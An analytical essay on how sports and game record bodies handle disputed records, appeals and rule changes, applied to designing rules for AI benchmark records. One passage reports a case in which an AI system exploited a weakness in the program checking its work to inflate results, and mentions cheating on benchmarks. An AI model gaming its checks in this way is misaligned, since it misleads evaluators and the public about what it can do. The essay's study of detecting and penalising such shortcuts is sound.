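At Sestriere in the Italian Alps in 1995, the Cuban long jumper Iván Pedroso jumped 8.96 metres, one centimetre further than Mike Powell's world record. The wind gauge showed a legal tailwind of 1.2 metres per second. According to Spikes, an athletics magazine on World Athletics' website, Pedroso received the keys to a Mercedes for breaking the record.

Then an amateur's video turned up. Rowbottom reported in *Athletics* that it showed a man in a blue jacket standing close to the wind gauge. The Spokesman-Review reported that he had moved in front of the gauge before each of Pedroso's jumps. Only four of the more than 60 wind readings at the meeting were legal, and three of those were Pedroso's. If four legal readings had fallen at random among 60 jumps, six of them Pedroso's, he would have had about a 1 in 450 chance of getting at least three.

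That is strong evidence of interference, but it doesn't show how hard the wind was blowing during the 8.96-metre jump or whether Pedroso knew about the man. The Italian federation never submitted the mark, so the world federation had no claim to refuse. In an interview with World Athletics (2018), Pedroso said he found out a month later. (Accounts still differ. Spikes' *Rules Is Rules* has an official blocking the gauge and no official reading at all.)

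Athletes have to show that the wind was legal, although they don't control the gauge. This was harsh on Pedroso if he knew nothing about the interference. But if officials had to prove that the wind was illegal, anyone could protect a doubtful record by blocking the gauge. An AI developer could also benefit from losing a log that weakens its claim. The claimant should therefore bear the burden of proof until ratification. After that, the challenger should bear it, because the body has already accepted the evidence and other developers have used the record as their target.

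Unlike Pedroso, an AI developer can usually repeat a run. Whoever lost the evidence should pay for the repeat. But the body should look for the original evidence first, because a second run may go differently. At the 2012 Olympics, the measuring system lost a throw by the German hammer thrower Betty Heidler. Officials offered her another, and she failed to improve on her earlier best. About 40 minutes after the competition ended, they found the missing measurement, 77.12 metres, which won her the bronze medal.

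### Broken rules

ARC Prize will investigate if it has reason to believe a submission broke its policy, for example by targeting its evaluation sets. Its board then makes a recommendation with advice from the academic panel. ARC Prize may remove the result, announce that it was invalid and bar the party from future tests, permanently if necessary. It promises to be open about the outcome.

These penalties are sensible, but ARC Prize sets no deadlines, mentions no right of reply or appeal, and doesn't explain how it would treat an accident. The FAI handles intent more carefully in its competition rules. It treats a mistake that brings no significant advantage as a technical infringement, and reserves "cheating" for intentionally breaking a rule to gain an advantage. It can still penalise an accidental breach.

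Intent is harder to judge in AI because a system may take a forbidden shortcut that nobody at the developer planned. In February 2025, the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced that its system had written programs for graphics chips that ran 10 to 100 times as fast as the usual versions. Outsiders found that the system had exploited a weakness in the program that checked its work, and Sakana AI revised its claims. Anthropic deals with the same problem by correcting for leaked answers, and METR does so by counting successes gained by cheating as failures.

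Correcting the score is enough when the system found the shortcut by itself and the developer cooperates. A ban should require evidence of human misconduct, such as staff reading the transcripts, noticing the shortcut and submitting the result anyway. An observer who helped hide the shortcut should lose the right to certify claims, just as the FAI withdraws an observer's appointment for a violation of duty.

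If investigators can identify every affected task, the body should mark those tasks as failed and check whether the claim still clears the margin. On a 120-task benchmark with a record of 60%, the margin on the same tasks is 8.8 points, so a new record needs 83 solved tasks. A claimant who solved 84 could lose one of them and keep the record, but not two. If nobody can tell how many tasks the shortcut affected, the body should void the result. (A shortcut that every entrant could have used is a fault in the benchmark and calls for a decision about the whole list.)

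### Which system competed

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised its high score on LMArena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous answers and vote for the one they prefer. The score, which put the model in second place, came from an experimental version that was tuned for conversation and that the public could not download. Meta had mentioned the experimental version in its announcement, but many readers missed this.

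LMArena responded that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised to appeal to voters. It published more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons and updated its policies to stress fair and reproducible evaluation. It also added the downloadable version to its leaderboard, where it ranked about 32nd.

Voters had preferred the experimental model's answers, so deleting its score would have discarded a valid measurement. The mistake was letting readers credit the score to a different model. A record body should list such a result under the exact version name, apply its rules for unreleased models, and test the public version separately.

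The developer should also have to prove that two versions are the same if it wants them to share a result. Outsiders can compare the versions' answers, but similar answers don't prove that the weights are identical. An official with a frozen copy of the tested model can compare its files directly with those of the other version.

### Correct results of uncertain origin

Some results need no witness because anyone can check them. An RSA number is the product of two large primes, published as a challenge because the primes are extremely hard to find. On 3 September 2026, Eric Lu factored the 260-digit RSA-260, breaking a record that had stood since February 2020. *50286...78379 (130-digits)* (Gudipati, 2026) gives one of the factors. An ordinary computer can divide RSA-260 by that factor in a fraction of a second and confirm that there is no remainder.

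The method was much less clear. Scientific American reported that Lu had offered few details beyond saying, perhaps as a joke, that he had used "good old paper and pencil". The magazine presumed that he had tried random primes until one worked, which can't be right because there are about 3 × 10^127 primes with 130 digits. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) later reported that Lu had used Devin, a coding agent made by his company, Cognition. On 19 September, Stephen Weis of Anthropic used Claude to factor a larger number, RSA-896.

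Both numbers could go onto a list of factoring records, but a list of AI records would first need an account of what the agents did. They adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics chips. This is impressive engineering, but someone who saw only "AI breaks factoring record" might think the agents had invented a new way to factor numbers.

A much angrier dispute began that month over a mathematical proof. On 8 September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems the Clay Mathematics Institute named in 2000. The proof shows that the equations for fluid flow can produce infinite speeds in a finite time, even when any outside force on the fluid is smooth. Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step, has verified it. People still have to confirm that the statement given to Lean matches the official problem, but they can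 do that without knowing who wrote the proof.

The night before, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had released a similar result for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. They had worked together privately, using several companies' models. Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had taken up their approach after hearing about their progress. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* reports his account and OpenAI's replies, and OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the company's timeline.

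| Question | Buckmaster's account | OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|
| Why did OpenAI start on 1 September? | It had heard about the pair's work | It had heard that two Millennium problems had been solved, and only later connected the rumour with the pair |
| Why did it consider an outside force? | Almost nobody else he knew of was taking this route | It gave different groups of agents every version of the official problem |
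| Did it use the pair's work? | He had put drafts into OpenAI's tool Codex and got no answer about training | No researcher or agent saw the work before its release |
| What did it offer the pair? | Either to publish its proof the day after they released their Euler result, or to let Buckmaster write up the Navier–Stokes result alone | A joint announcement recognising their priority |

Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics research, called the allegations "false and inflammatory". Buckmaster wrote that he did not know whether OpenAI had used the pair's data and was not accusing anyone. He also alleged that Bubeck had wanted Alpöge removed as an author because of Alpöge's job at Anthropic. That allegation concerns how people behaved in a negotiation and has no bearing on who found the proof.

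OpenAI has a good answer to the suspicion that a tip led it to consider outside forces. Two of the four versions in the official problem allow an outside force, so a team that tried all four would have considered one anyway. The two Euler results also differ, because OpenAI's agents solved the version with no outside force. Scientific American reports that Bubeck described the agents' method as totally different from the pair's.

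Even if no mathematics leaked, the rumour could still have helped, because news that somebody has solved a famous problem is a reason to spend heavily on it. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, reports that the effort cost millions of dollars, and quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on why it began: "We were curious if ours could do it too."

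Nobody outside OpenAI can settle the question about training data. OpenAI first said it could not rule out an indirect benefit from "de-identified data" about the pair's use of its products, though it thought this unlikely. It later said Buckmaster's prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced the model. If that is correct, the model didn't learn the finished argument from Codex, because the pair didn't make their breakthrough until 15 August. It could still have learned from older drafts. It is also unclear whether Buckmaster had a business account, which OpenAI excludes from training by default, or a personal one.

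Much of the credit belongs to two mathematicians on neither side, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Quanta Magazine reports that both teams relied heavily on a strategy the two developed. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called them the heroes of the story, and Buckmaster also credits them with the main ideas.

OpenAI's own account is enough to decide how autonomous the system was. About 10,000 agents produced the proof, but people chose the problems, moved agents to Navier–Stokes when it looked promising, and gave the agents the Euler solution. People also used Codex to collect each group's best ideas and pass them to the other groups. The result therefore belongs in a category for systems that people direct during the attempt.

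A record body could therefore accept the proof now, place it in that category, credit Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa for the strategy, and mark the data question as open. Buckmaster has called for an independent investigation. An investigator would need the dated prompts, a log of what the agents read, and the sources and dates of the training data. OpenAI says it offered to show the pair all its prompts, which would help with everything except the training data.

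The episode also shows the danger of requiring public notice before an attempt. The mathematician Terence Tao warned that even a rumour can now set off a huge AI effort that overtakes the original research. Notice is harmless for a well-known benchmark, but it could give away a promising research direction. Researchers could instead deposit a cryptographic hash of each draft. If Buckmaster and Alpöge had done so on 15 August, they could later have proved what they had on that date without revealing it sooner. The hash would not have shown whether anyone at OpenAI had seen the draft.

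### The FAI's appeals procedure

The FAI gives a national organisation several chances to challenge a refused record.

| Step | Time limit for filing | Who decides | Time limit for deciding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | 30 days after the FAI explains the refusal | Leaders of the relevant sport's commission | One month |
| Protest | 15 days after the decision on the complaint | FAI secretary general, with leaders of the general commission | One month |
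| Appeal | 90 days | Tribunal of three people independent of the parties | None stated |
| Court of Arbitration for Sport | 21 days after the tribunal publishes its decision | The court, in Lausanne | Outside the FAI's control |

Each step takes the case further from the people who made the original decision. The national organisation has to pay for a protest but gets the money back if it wins, which discourages weak protests without penalising good ones. The FAI's earlier decision stands while it considers the protest, so the losing side can't delay the result by filing one.

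The process is slow, however. If everyone used all the time allowed, the case would reach the court after about 216 days plus however long the tribunal took.

Some of the FAI's rules also fit records poorly. The 90 days for an appeal start the day after a jury closes the event, but a pilot who flies alone to set a record may have no jury. More seriously, if the rules are read literally, a rival who thinks the FAI was wrong to accept a record has no way to challenge it. The FAI allows 90 days for an appeal before a certification becomes final, but an appeal requires an earlier protest, a protest requires a decision on a complaint, and the complaint procedure covers only refusals. The FAI would presumably find a way to hear the challenge, but an AI body should write its procedure for challenging accepted records first, because competitors will use it often.

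### Late evidence in the *Donkey Kong* case

Billy Mitchell was famous for his scores on the arcade game *Donkey Kong*. Twin Galaxies, an organisation that keeps video game records, required players to set their scores on original, unmodified arcade hardware. Perfect Pacman's *Settlement part one* (2024), from a blog hostile to Mitchell, recounts a first challenge in 2017, in which Jeremy Young, a forum moderator, argued that a video connected with one of the scores was fake. Twin Galaxies' owner decided that this didn't prove the score was fake too.

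Young returned on 2 February 2018 with better evidence. On Mitchell's tapes, the game drew the screens between stages in a way that Young said original hardware could not. Several people then tested the claim, and Game Informer's *Billy Mitchell stripped of all his scores and banned by Twin Galaxies* (2018) notes that Mitchell had engaged one of the testers himself.

On 12 April, Twin Galaxies ruled that the tapes of two of Mitchell's scores, 1,047,200 and 1,050,200, had not come from an original, unmodified circuit board. It didn't decide whether he had used an emulator, a program that imitates the arcade machine, because any unapproved hardware broke the rule. Shacknews' *Billy Mitchell Banned by Twin Galaxies, All Donkey Kong Score Records Stripped* reports that Twin Galaxies had too little direct evidence for a firm finding on a third score, 1,062,800. Twin Galaxies still removed all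 of Mitchell's scores and banned him, according to Nintendo Life's *Steve Wiebe recognised as first million point Donkey Kong record holder* (2018).

Mitchell sued Twin Galaxies, and in *Declaration of William Mitchell* (2020) he accused it of defaming him by stating as fact that he had not used original hardware. In November 2023, an expert, Dr Zyda, suggested that ageing components in a genuine machine could also have produced the images, according to Slashdot's *Billy Mitchell and Twin Galaxies Settle Lawsuits On Donkey Kong World Records*. Retro Dodo adds that Zyda thought a definitive answer unlikely.

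The two sides settled in January 2024, before trial. Twin Galaxies restored Mitchell's scores to a historical database of scores from before the organisation changed hands in 2014, but not to the current leaderboard. In a statement quoted in Video Games Chronicle's *Billy Mitchell’s controversial Donkey Kong high scores have been partially reinstated*, Twin Galaxies took "no official stance" on how the submitted recordings were made.

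So the verdict changed without anyone establishing what had happened. In 2018, Twin Galaxies had accepted that original hardware *could not* have produced the images, and one plausible alternative is enough to undermine that finding. If it had found only that the tapes did not prove the use of original hardware, Zyda's opinion would not have undermined the finding. A record body can withdraw a record for lack of proof without declaring that the claimant cheated, and it should do so when that is all the evidence supports.

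Removing all of Mitchell's scores also went further than the findings justified. The better response would have been to reopen his other scores and examine each one, though there is a case for removing them all, since old scores often depend on trust and someone who submits two false tapes has lost it. If an AI developer cheats on one benchmark, the body should likewise audit the developer's other records before deleting them.

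### Rules for AI disputes

Anyone should be able to submit evidence about an AI record. An amateur cameraman exposed the problem with Pedroso's wind readings, and a forum moderator brought the case against Mitchell. Outsiders can also help a claimant. At the 2013 World Championships, officials ruled a throw by the German shot-putter David Storl a foul, then reversed the decision after looking at a press photographer's pictures. That throw put Storl in the lead, and he won the title.

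Appeals should be open to fewer people, because they cost more to hear. The claimant, the current record holder and anyone with a pending claim have a direct interest, and a refundable fee would discourage them from appealing every decision. A developer's employees may have the best evidence of cheating, so the body should accept information in confidence but look for independent confirmation before acting on it.

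A record should stay on the list during a dispute. The body should label the record "disputed" once it decides that the objection, if true, would change the result. Labelling it as soon as an objection arrives would let a competitor cast doubt on any record by filing a form. A pending claim should remain pending until the body has decided the dispute.

The body should also keep claims that failed only because of a disputed record. Suppose a score of 75% replaces a record of 60%, and another developer then submits 70%. The body has to refuse the 70% at first. If it later voids the 75%, it should reconsider the 70% without asking for a new run, since its developer may have withdrawn the model by then.

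The whole procedure could be finished within 88 days. After the body announces a record, people would have 30 days to object. The body would decide within 14 days, the losing side would have another 14 to appeal, and three outsiders would rule on the appeal within 30. Outside arbitration would be worth the extra time only for bans and findings of deliberate cheating, which can do lasting damage to a company or a person.

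The FAI can reopen a final decision if "major new factual issues" emerge that could have affected it. An AI body should apply the same test to both records and refusals. Evidence of fraud should have no time limit. For honest mistakes, the body could stop accepting new evidence when it closes the benchmark's list, since few people will be using the result by then. It should keep the logs at least until then and ask the developer to keep the frozen model. In the Mitchell case, investigators had to test whatever old equipment he could still provide.

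Finally, the body should publish its reasons, including what it could not establish. It may have to remove private test items and trade secrets from the public version, but the appeal panel should see everything. As part of its settlement with Mitchell, Twin Galaxies agreed to take the dispute thread offline, which makes it harder for later readers to compare the original evidence with Zyda's explanation. An AI records body that changes a decision should leave the old one online and attach the new one to it.

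## What sports federations did with old records when rules changed

When a federation redesigns the javelin or bans a type of swimsuit, athletes can no longer compete under the conditions that produced the old records. Even if those records were fully documented and set within the rules, the federation has to decide whether they still count, as the owner of an AI benchmark does after changing its tasks. Athletics, swimming, cycling and weightlifting have made different choices, so their record lists work as rough natural experiments. Training and talent also changed over time, which hides any small effects of the rule changes, but some of the effects were very large.

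### The javelin's new list in 1986

In July 1984, the East German Uwe Hohn threw the men's javelin 104.80 metres in Berlin. As Nag explains in *Javelin throw world records*, this was the only throw beyond 100 metres in modern javelin history, and officials thought throws were becoming too long to be safe in many stadiums. From April 1986, World Athletics, then the IAAF, required a men's javelin with its centre of gravity 4 centimetres further forward, which makes it dip sooner and land shorter.

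The IAAF closed the old list with Hohn at the top and opened a new one. The West German Klaus Tafelmeier set the first record on the new list in September 1986 with a throw of 85.74 metres, about 19 metres short of Hohn's. The Czech thrower Jan Zelezny raised the new record to 98.48 metres in May 1996, and it still stood 25 years later. If the IAAF had kept a single list, nobody would have broken Hohn's record for at least 35 years.

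In 1999 the IAAF introduced a redesigned women's javelin and started a new list of records for it, as it had for men in 1986. Petra Felke held the record with the old javelin, at 80 metres. Barbora Spotakova set the record with the new one, 72.28 metres, in 2008.

Separating the lists was easy because every thrower changed javelins at the same time, so the date of a throw is enough to show which list it belongs on. Hohn also kept some recognition, since fans still call his throw of 104.80 metres the "eternal world record".

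### The javelin records that the IAAF deleted

Manufacturers soon found ways to recover the lost distance. According to European Athletics' *Remember when... Czech Republic's Jan Zelezny threw over 95 metres*, they added serrations behind the grip from 1990 and later put an extra piece of metal inside the javelin. In June 1991, the Finn Seppo Räty threw a rough-tailed javelin 96.96 metres.

Later that year, the IAAF banned rough-tailed javelins and voided the records set with them. The world record went back to 89.58 metres, which Steve Backley of Britain had thrown in July 1990. Backley also lost a 90.98-metre throw he had made with a rough-tailed javelin.

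Neither Hohn nor Räty had broken a rule, yet the IAAF archived Hohn's record and deleted Räty's. One argument for treating them differently is that Hohn used the ordinary javelin of the time, whereas Räty's rough-tailed javelin restored distance that the IAAF had deliberately removed. But Räty threw before the ban, and the IAAF could have kept a closed list of rough-tailed throws without affecting the new record.

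The event recovered quickly from the 1991 deletions. Backley threw 91.46 metres in January 1992, within months of getting the record back. That July, Zelezny threw 94.74 metres in Oslo, but The Independent's *Sport in Short* (1992) reported that the IAAF refused to ratify the throw because the javelin did not meet the specifications. This was less disruptive than the deletions because Zelezny's throw had never been listed as a record.

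The IAAF settled the specifications in July 1992, and they were still in force almost 28 years later. In April 1993, Zelezny threw 95.54 metres in South Africa with a javelin borrowed from Tom Petranoff, who had once held the record with the pre-1986 type. In 1996 he threw 98.48 metres, finally passing the mark Räty had lost five years earlier.

### Swimming's suit-era records

Swimming's world federation, FINA (now World Aquatics), approved a full-body racing suit in 1999. According to *Swimming's Flip Turn* (Spurrell, 2026), Speedo launched the LZR Racer in February 2008. The suit contained polyurethane, a plastic that repelled water and trapped small pockets of air. Most experts thought this made swimmers more buoyant, though researchers still disagree about how much. Speedo's competitors then made suits entirely of polyurethane, which were even faster.

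On 24 July 2009, FINA's member nations voted 168 to six for strict limits on swimsuits, but the limits took effect only in 2010. Swimmers could still wear almost anything at the 2009 world championships in Rome, where they set 43 world records. These came in 32 of the 40 events, according to *Is the athlete or the equipment?* (2011). The next-highest total at any meet is 29, from the 1976 Olympics, where swimmers first wore goggles.

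Some of the improvements were large. Paul Biedermann of Germany, who had finished fifth in the 200-metre freestyle at the 2008 Olympics, took almost a second off Michael Phelps's world record in the event. Swimming World's *Is It Untouchable?* recounts that Zhang Lin of China lowered the 800-metre freestyle record by 6.53 seconds. FINA had already decided to ban the suits, but it delayed the ban, which gave swimmers one last chance to set records in them.

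Since January 2010, swimmers have had to wear textile suits that reach no further than from navel to knee for men and from shoulder to knee for women. That month, FINA's bureau met in Bangkok to discuss the old records. Swimming World reported that swimmers had set more than 250 of them between February 2008 and December 2009, and that the bureau considered two proposals: keeping separate lists for times from before 2008 and times from the suit era, or going back to the times from before 2008. The bureau apparently rejected both, though it planned to discuss the matter again, and the records stayed.

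Nobody broke a world record in a 50-metre pool in 2010, and swimmers broke only two in 2011. But SwimSwam (2022) counted 69 records in individual events between 2010 and 2022, 41 by women and 28 by men.

Swimmers broke more suit-era records in 2026. In March, the Australian Cameron McEvoy beat the 2009 record for the 50-metre freestyle by 0.03 seconds, World Aquatics reported. On 1 July, SwimSwam published an opinion piece in *Shouts From The Stands* (2026) on whether the women's 200-metre butterfly record, which Liu Zige of China set in October 2009, should still count. Later that month, the Canadian Summer McIntosh beat Liu's record by 0.16 seconds, swimming 2:01.65. No other swimmer had come within two seconds of Liu's time.

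Liu's was the last women's record from the suit era. NBC Sports' *Summer McIntosh breaks oldest women's swimming world record* lists the five that remained, out of 40 events on the current Olympic programme:

- men's 200-metre freestyle
- men's 800-metre freestyle
- men's 200-metre backstroke
- men's 4 × 100-metre freestyle relay
- men's 4 × 200-metre freestyle relay

Zhang's 800-metre time of 7:32.12 may last the longest. In August 2026, Johannes Liebmann of Germany won the European title in 7:37.59. That was a European record, according to World Aquatics (2026), but it was more than five seconds slower than Zhang's time.

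### What closed the gap

Spurrell doubts that better athletes and training alone could have beaten the suit-era records. Phelps set 39 world records and wore one of the fast suits, yet no longer holds an individual record. Spurrell thinks other technology has made up much of the difference, such as deeper pools and a wedge that stops swimmers' feet from slipping at the start of backstroke races.

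Technology probably contributed, but Spurrell does not measure how much. The wedge can't have helped the freestyle swimmers who broke records, and one of the five surviving records is in backstroke. Spurrell's other explanation, that the ban slowed men more than women, has better support. Women are still allowed to cover most of the body, while men went from full-body suits to shorts. SwimSwam considers the same explanation. Women set more records than men in each year from 2012 to 2017, and all five surviving records belong to men.

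People had also worried that the public would lose interest if nobody could break a record. Spurrell found that USA Swimming's membership grew by 20% between 2010 and 2017, even though records were unusually scarce in the first years after the ban. Membership is an imperfect measure of public interest because it counts people who join a club, not people who watch races, but the growth suggests that the sport can survive a few years without many records.

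FINA declined to open a second list of records, but swimming journalists have created one. When Ahmed Jaouadi of Tunisia won the 2025 world title over 800 metres in 7:36.88, SwimSwam's *Tunisia's Ahmed Jaouadi Rips 7:36.88 800 Free Textile World Record* (2025) called the swim a textile world record, a title that World Aquatics does not award. Only two men had ever swum faster, both in 2009. Without the word "textile", a reader would see only the third-fastest performer in history and could easily miss that this was the best swim yet under the present rules.

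(Powerlifting has official lists of this kind. Spurrell notes that it keeps separate records for "raw" lifters and for those who wear supportive equipment.)

### Cycling's Hour Record

The Hour Record is the longest distance a cyclist has ridden on a track in one hour. In September 1996, the British rider Chris Boardman covered 56.375 kilometres in Manchester in the "Superman" position, with both arms stretched out in front. The Union Cycliste Internationale (UCI), cycling's world federation, then tightened its equipment rules, and riders could no longer use that position.

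The UCI split the record on 9 September 2000, according to its own press release, which Bikemagic (2000) reprinted in full. Some accounts date the change to 1997, when the equipment rules began to apply. The UCI split the record because, it said, the new rules would make Boardman's distance "virtually impossible to beat".

The UCI gave the title "UCI Hour Record" to Eddy Merckx, who had ridden 49.43195 kilometres in Mexico on 25 October 1972. Challengers had to use similar equipment and let the UCI check it first. Boardman's ride became the "Best Hour Performance", which riders could try to beat under the ordinary equipment rules. The women's record also reverted from Jeannie Longo's 48.159 kilometres, set in 1996, to Cornelia van Oosten-Hage's 43.083 kilometres, set in 1978.

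Under the UCI's rules, cyclists could either use a modern bicycle to attempt a distance that the UCI itself considered almost unreachable, or attempt a reachable distance on a bicycle designed like one from 1972. Bikemagic called the equipment rules "daft" and accused the UCI of favouring the past.

Boardman beat Merckx's distance by about 10 metres in October 2000. The Czech rider Ondrej Sosenka raised the record to 49.700 kilometres in 2005, which still stood in 2014. The official men's record rose by only 268 metres in the 14 years after the split. Cyclingnews wrote in *New UCI rules bring life back to cycling's Hour Record* that the UCI had "killed off interest" in the record.

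In 2014, the UCI went back to one list and allowed any bicycle that was legal in endurance track races, including those with aerodynamic handlebars and disc wheels. Men had to beat Sosenka's distance, and women had to beat the 46.065 kilometres of the Dutch rider Leontien Zijlaard-van Moorsel. Both riders had used equipment that met the old and new rules. The UCI did not bring back Boardman's 56.375 kilometres.

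Riders responded quickly, and five men broke the record between September 2014 and June 2015. In October 2022 the Italian Filippo Ganna rode 56.792 kilometres, further than Boardman. The distance to beat was almost the same in 2000 and 2014, so the change in permitted equipment must explain most of the difference. Modern bicycles made the distance much easier to reach, and cyclists could attempt the record on the type of bicycle they already raced.

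Because the starting mark was low, for eight years each new holder of the official record had ridden less far than Boardman. Anyone who wanted to know the farthest a cyclist had ridden in an hour had to check the retired list as well.

### Weightlifting's opening standards

Weightlifters compete in bodyweight classes, which the International Weightlifting Federation (IWF) has redrawn several times. A lifter who set a record in the old 89-kilogram class may have been too heavy for a new 88-kilogram class, so the IWF starts its new record lists with opening standards. A lifter must beat the standard by at least one kilogram to set the first record.

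In 1998, the International Weightlifting Federation (IWF) set record standards based on earlier best performances. Ten years later, lifters had beaten all but four of them. The IWF (2008) dropped those four and gave the records to the athletes with the best actual lifts since 1998.

In 2018, the IWF drew a trend line through the records in the old weight classes and used it to calculate a value for each new class. Senior men had to beat 95% of that value and senior women 92%. The IWF chose these percentages by looking at the average winning results from three world championships, and it used lower percentages for younger lifters.

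Some of these standards were still too high for the lifters in those classes. Weightlifting House's *The New Weightlifting World Standards, Explained* (2025) lists six that nobody had beaten by 2025, including all three in the women's 87-kilogram class, even though women's standards were discounted more. Weightlifting House expects the next 86-kilogram class to have the same problem unless it is in the Olympics, presumably because strong lifters move to classes where they can win a medal. In 2018 the IWF had agreed to reconsider unbeaten standards after 2020 and let the best actual lift become the record, but it evidently left some of them in place.

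For the new classes of June 2025, the IWF fitted a curve to the old records. IWF's *Methodology for Establishing World Standards for the New Bodyweight Categories* gives the formula as

f(x) = ax² + bx + c

where x is bodyweight, f(x) is the estimated record, and a, b and c are the numbers that make the curve fit best. The standard is 0.97 × f(x). In the snatch, which means lifting the bar overhead in one movement, the curve gave about 180 kilograms for men in the 88-kilogram class. Taking 97% of that produced a standard of 175, so the first record had to be at least 176. The IWF wanted standards that were high enough for prestige but that somebody could beat within a reasonable time.

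The method has two flaws. The IWF states that it used actual records, not estimates, but two of the ten points on its curve for the men's snatch were standards from 2018 that nobody had beaten, so at those bodyweights the curve was based on earlier guesses.

The other flaw is that some standards were lower than the records of lighter men.

| New class, men's snatch | Opening standard | Old record in a lighter class |
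|---|---|---|
| 79 kg | 165 kg | 169 kg, in the 73 kg class |
| 94 kg | 181 kg | 183 kg, in the 89 kg class |
| 110 kg | 195 kg | 200 kg, in the 109 kg class |

A man could set the first world record in the 110-kilogram class by lifting 196 kilograms, although a man weighing under 109 kilograms had already lifted 200. The threshold was this low because the curve smoothed out exceptional lifts and the International Weightlifting Federation (IWF) then subtracted another 3%.

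IWF's *New American Record Standards Established* (2018) reports that in 2018 USA Weightlifting let athletes who held American records in lighter classes also hold them in the new classes if their lifts were above the new standard. Under that rule, the 200-kilogram lift would have gone straight onto the 110-kilogram list.

The IWF changed the classes again on 1 August 2026. This time it kept the records and standards in classes with unchanged limits, such as the men's 60-kilogram class, because they were at most 14 months old. For the other classes, it drew a new curve and set the standards at 98% of it, up from 97% in 2025. The higher percentage did not necessarily make the standards stricter, because the IWF now openly included existing standards as well as records when drawing the curve. An unbeaten standard from 2025 was already 3% below the 2025 curve. A new standard based entirely on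 such marks would be about 95% of the 2025 curve (0.97 × 0.98), even if lifters were no weaker. The IWF could avoid this by removing the earlier discount before it fits the next curve.

### Moving old lifts into new classes

British Weight Lifting announced in *New weightlifting bodyweight categories to launch on 1 August 2026* that it would automatically move all its historical results into the new classes. It could do this because it had recorded each athlete's exact bodyweight at the time.

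Suppose two men competed in the 79-kilogram class in 2025, one weighing 74.6 kilograms and the other 78. The new classes have limits of 75 and 85 kilograms, so the first man's result goes into the 75-kilogram class and the second man's into the 85-kilogram class. If the federation had saved only the name of the old class, it could not have told which new class each result belonged in.

British Weight Lifting has used this method cautiously for records. During the 2025 change, it reassigned old results for its rankings but archived the British records and prepared new standards (British Weight Lifting, 2025). For 2026, it promised continuity of records too, but its *2026 Competition Updates* also promised new record standards. It is unclear whether an old lift can still hold a record after the move.

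The IWF corrected its youth record list when it added a women's class in 2017. It checked youth results back to 1998 against the athletes' actual bodyweights, according to its *Youth World Record Review* (2017). The original list had relied on records that continental federations sent in, and the logged bodyweights let the IWF replace those figures with its own.

Reassignment works for weightlifting because the rule change moves only the boundaries between classes and leaves the lift the same. It would not work for the javelin, because even an official with perfect data on Hohn's throw would not know how far he could have thrown the 1986 javelin.

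### How the changes compare

| Change | Treatment of old marks | Mark to beat afterwards | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men's javelin, 1986 | 104.80 m stayed on a closed list | None | Record reached 98.48 m in 1996 |
| Rough-tailed javelins, 1991 | IAAF voided 96.96 m | 89.58 m | Backley improved it in January 1992 |
| Swimsuits, 2010 | FINA kept every record | Suit-era times | Five of 40 remained in July 2026 |
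| Hour Record, 2000 | 56.375 km moved to a second list | 49.432 km | Record rose by 268 m in 14 years |
| Hour Record, 2014 | 56.375 km stayed off the list | 49.700 km | Ganna rode 56.792 km in 2022 |
| Weight classes, 2018 | IWF archived the old lists | 95% (men) or 92% (women) of the trend line | At least six standards unbeaten by 2025 |
| Weight classes, 2025 | IWF archived the old lists | 97% of the curve | IWF changed the classes again after 14 months |
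| Weight classes, 2026 | IWF kept marks in unchanged classes | 98% of the curve in new classes | Too early to tell |

How far a rule change sets a record back is a poor guide to whether athletes will keep breaking it. The javelin record dropped by 7.6% in 1991, and athletes soon improved it. The Hour Record dropped by 12.3% in 2000 and then barely moved. Swimming records weren't set back at all, and swimmers were breaking them regularly again within a few years.

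It seems to matter more whether athletes already compete under the conditions the record requires. Swimmers wore the new suits at every meet, so each big race was also a chance to set a record. A cyclist who wanted to beat Merckx's record had to prepare on a bicycle of little use in other events. Weightlifting may show a milder version of the same problem, if the strongest lifters avoid classes that are not in the Olympics. This explanation fits the cases, but they are too few to rule out others.

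### When record holders object

Federations have abandoned some retroactive changes. Paula Radcliffe set a marathon record of 2:15:25 in London in 2003, running with male pacemakers. In 2011, the IAAF decided that women's road records would count only if set in races without men, because men can set the pace for a woman all the way to the finish. It planned to apply the rule to existing records and reclassify Radcliffe's time as a "world best", but later dropped the plan.

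Under the new rule, the record would have been the 2:17:42 that Radcliffe ran in a women-only race in 2005, instead of the 2:15:25 she ran in a mixed race in 2003. She would have held the record either way, so the argument was about whether the IAAF should withdraw recognition it had already given. There was a good reason to separate the two types of race, since men can pace women in mixed races, but Radcliffe had followed the rules of 2003. After she and race organisers protested, the IAAF let the 2:15:25 stand in November 2011. It later kept separate women's records for mixed and women-only races, which dealt with the pacing problem without removing Radcliffe's 2003 record.

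European Athletics went much further in 2017. Many people suspected that doping lay behind some older records, so it proposed recognising a record only if the athlete had passed an agreed number of drug tests in the preceding months and testers had kept a sample for ten years for retesting. The IAAF had stored samples only since 2005, so records set before then would have lost their status.

Supporters could argue that nobody could ever test those athletes properly, and that an undetected cheat might otherwise keep a record for decades. Radcliffe and the British triple jumper Jonathan Edwards, whose record dated from 1995, objected strongly. The proposal would have removed their records on the same basis as those of people who had cheated, without any evidence against either of them.

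The reset that European Athletics proposed in 2017 had a weaker basis than the IAAF's deletion of Räty's throw in 1991. The IAAF knew what kind of javelin Räty had used and what was wrong with it, whereas the reset would have cast doubt on everyone who competed before 2005 because of when they competed. The IAAF did not adopt the reset, and Zelezny's 98.48 metres, from 1996, remained the javelin record.

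## When a benchmark change should void, separate or keep old AI results

The owner of an AI benchmark may have to change it several times a year, and the reason for each change affects what should happen to earlier results.

| Change | Effect on old scores |
|---|---|
| Corrected answer key | Some right answers had counted as wrong, or the reverse |
| Leaked tasks | Newer systems may recall answers that older ones had to work out |
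| Closed loophole | Some passes did not involve doing the task |
| New harness | Old systems had different information or tools |
| New task set | Old systems took an easier or harder test |
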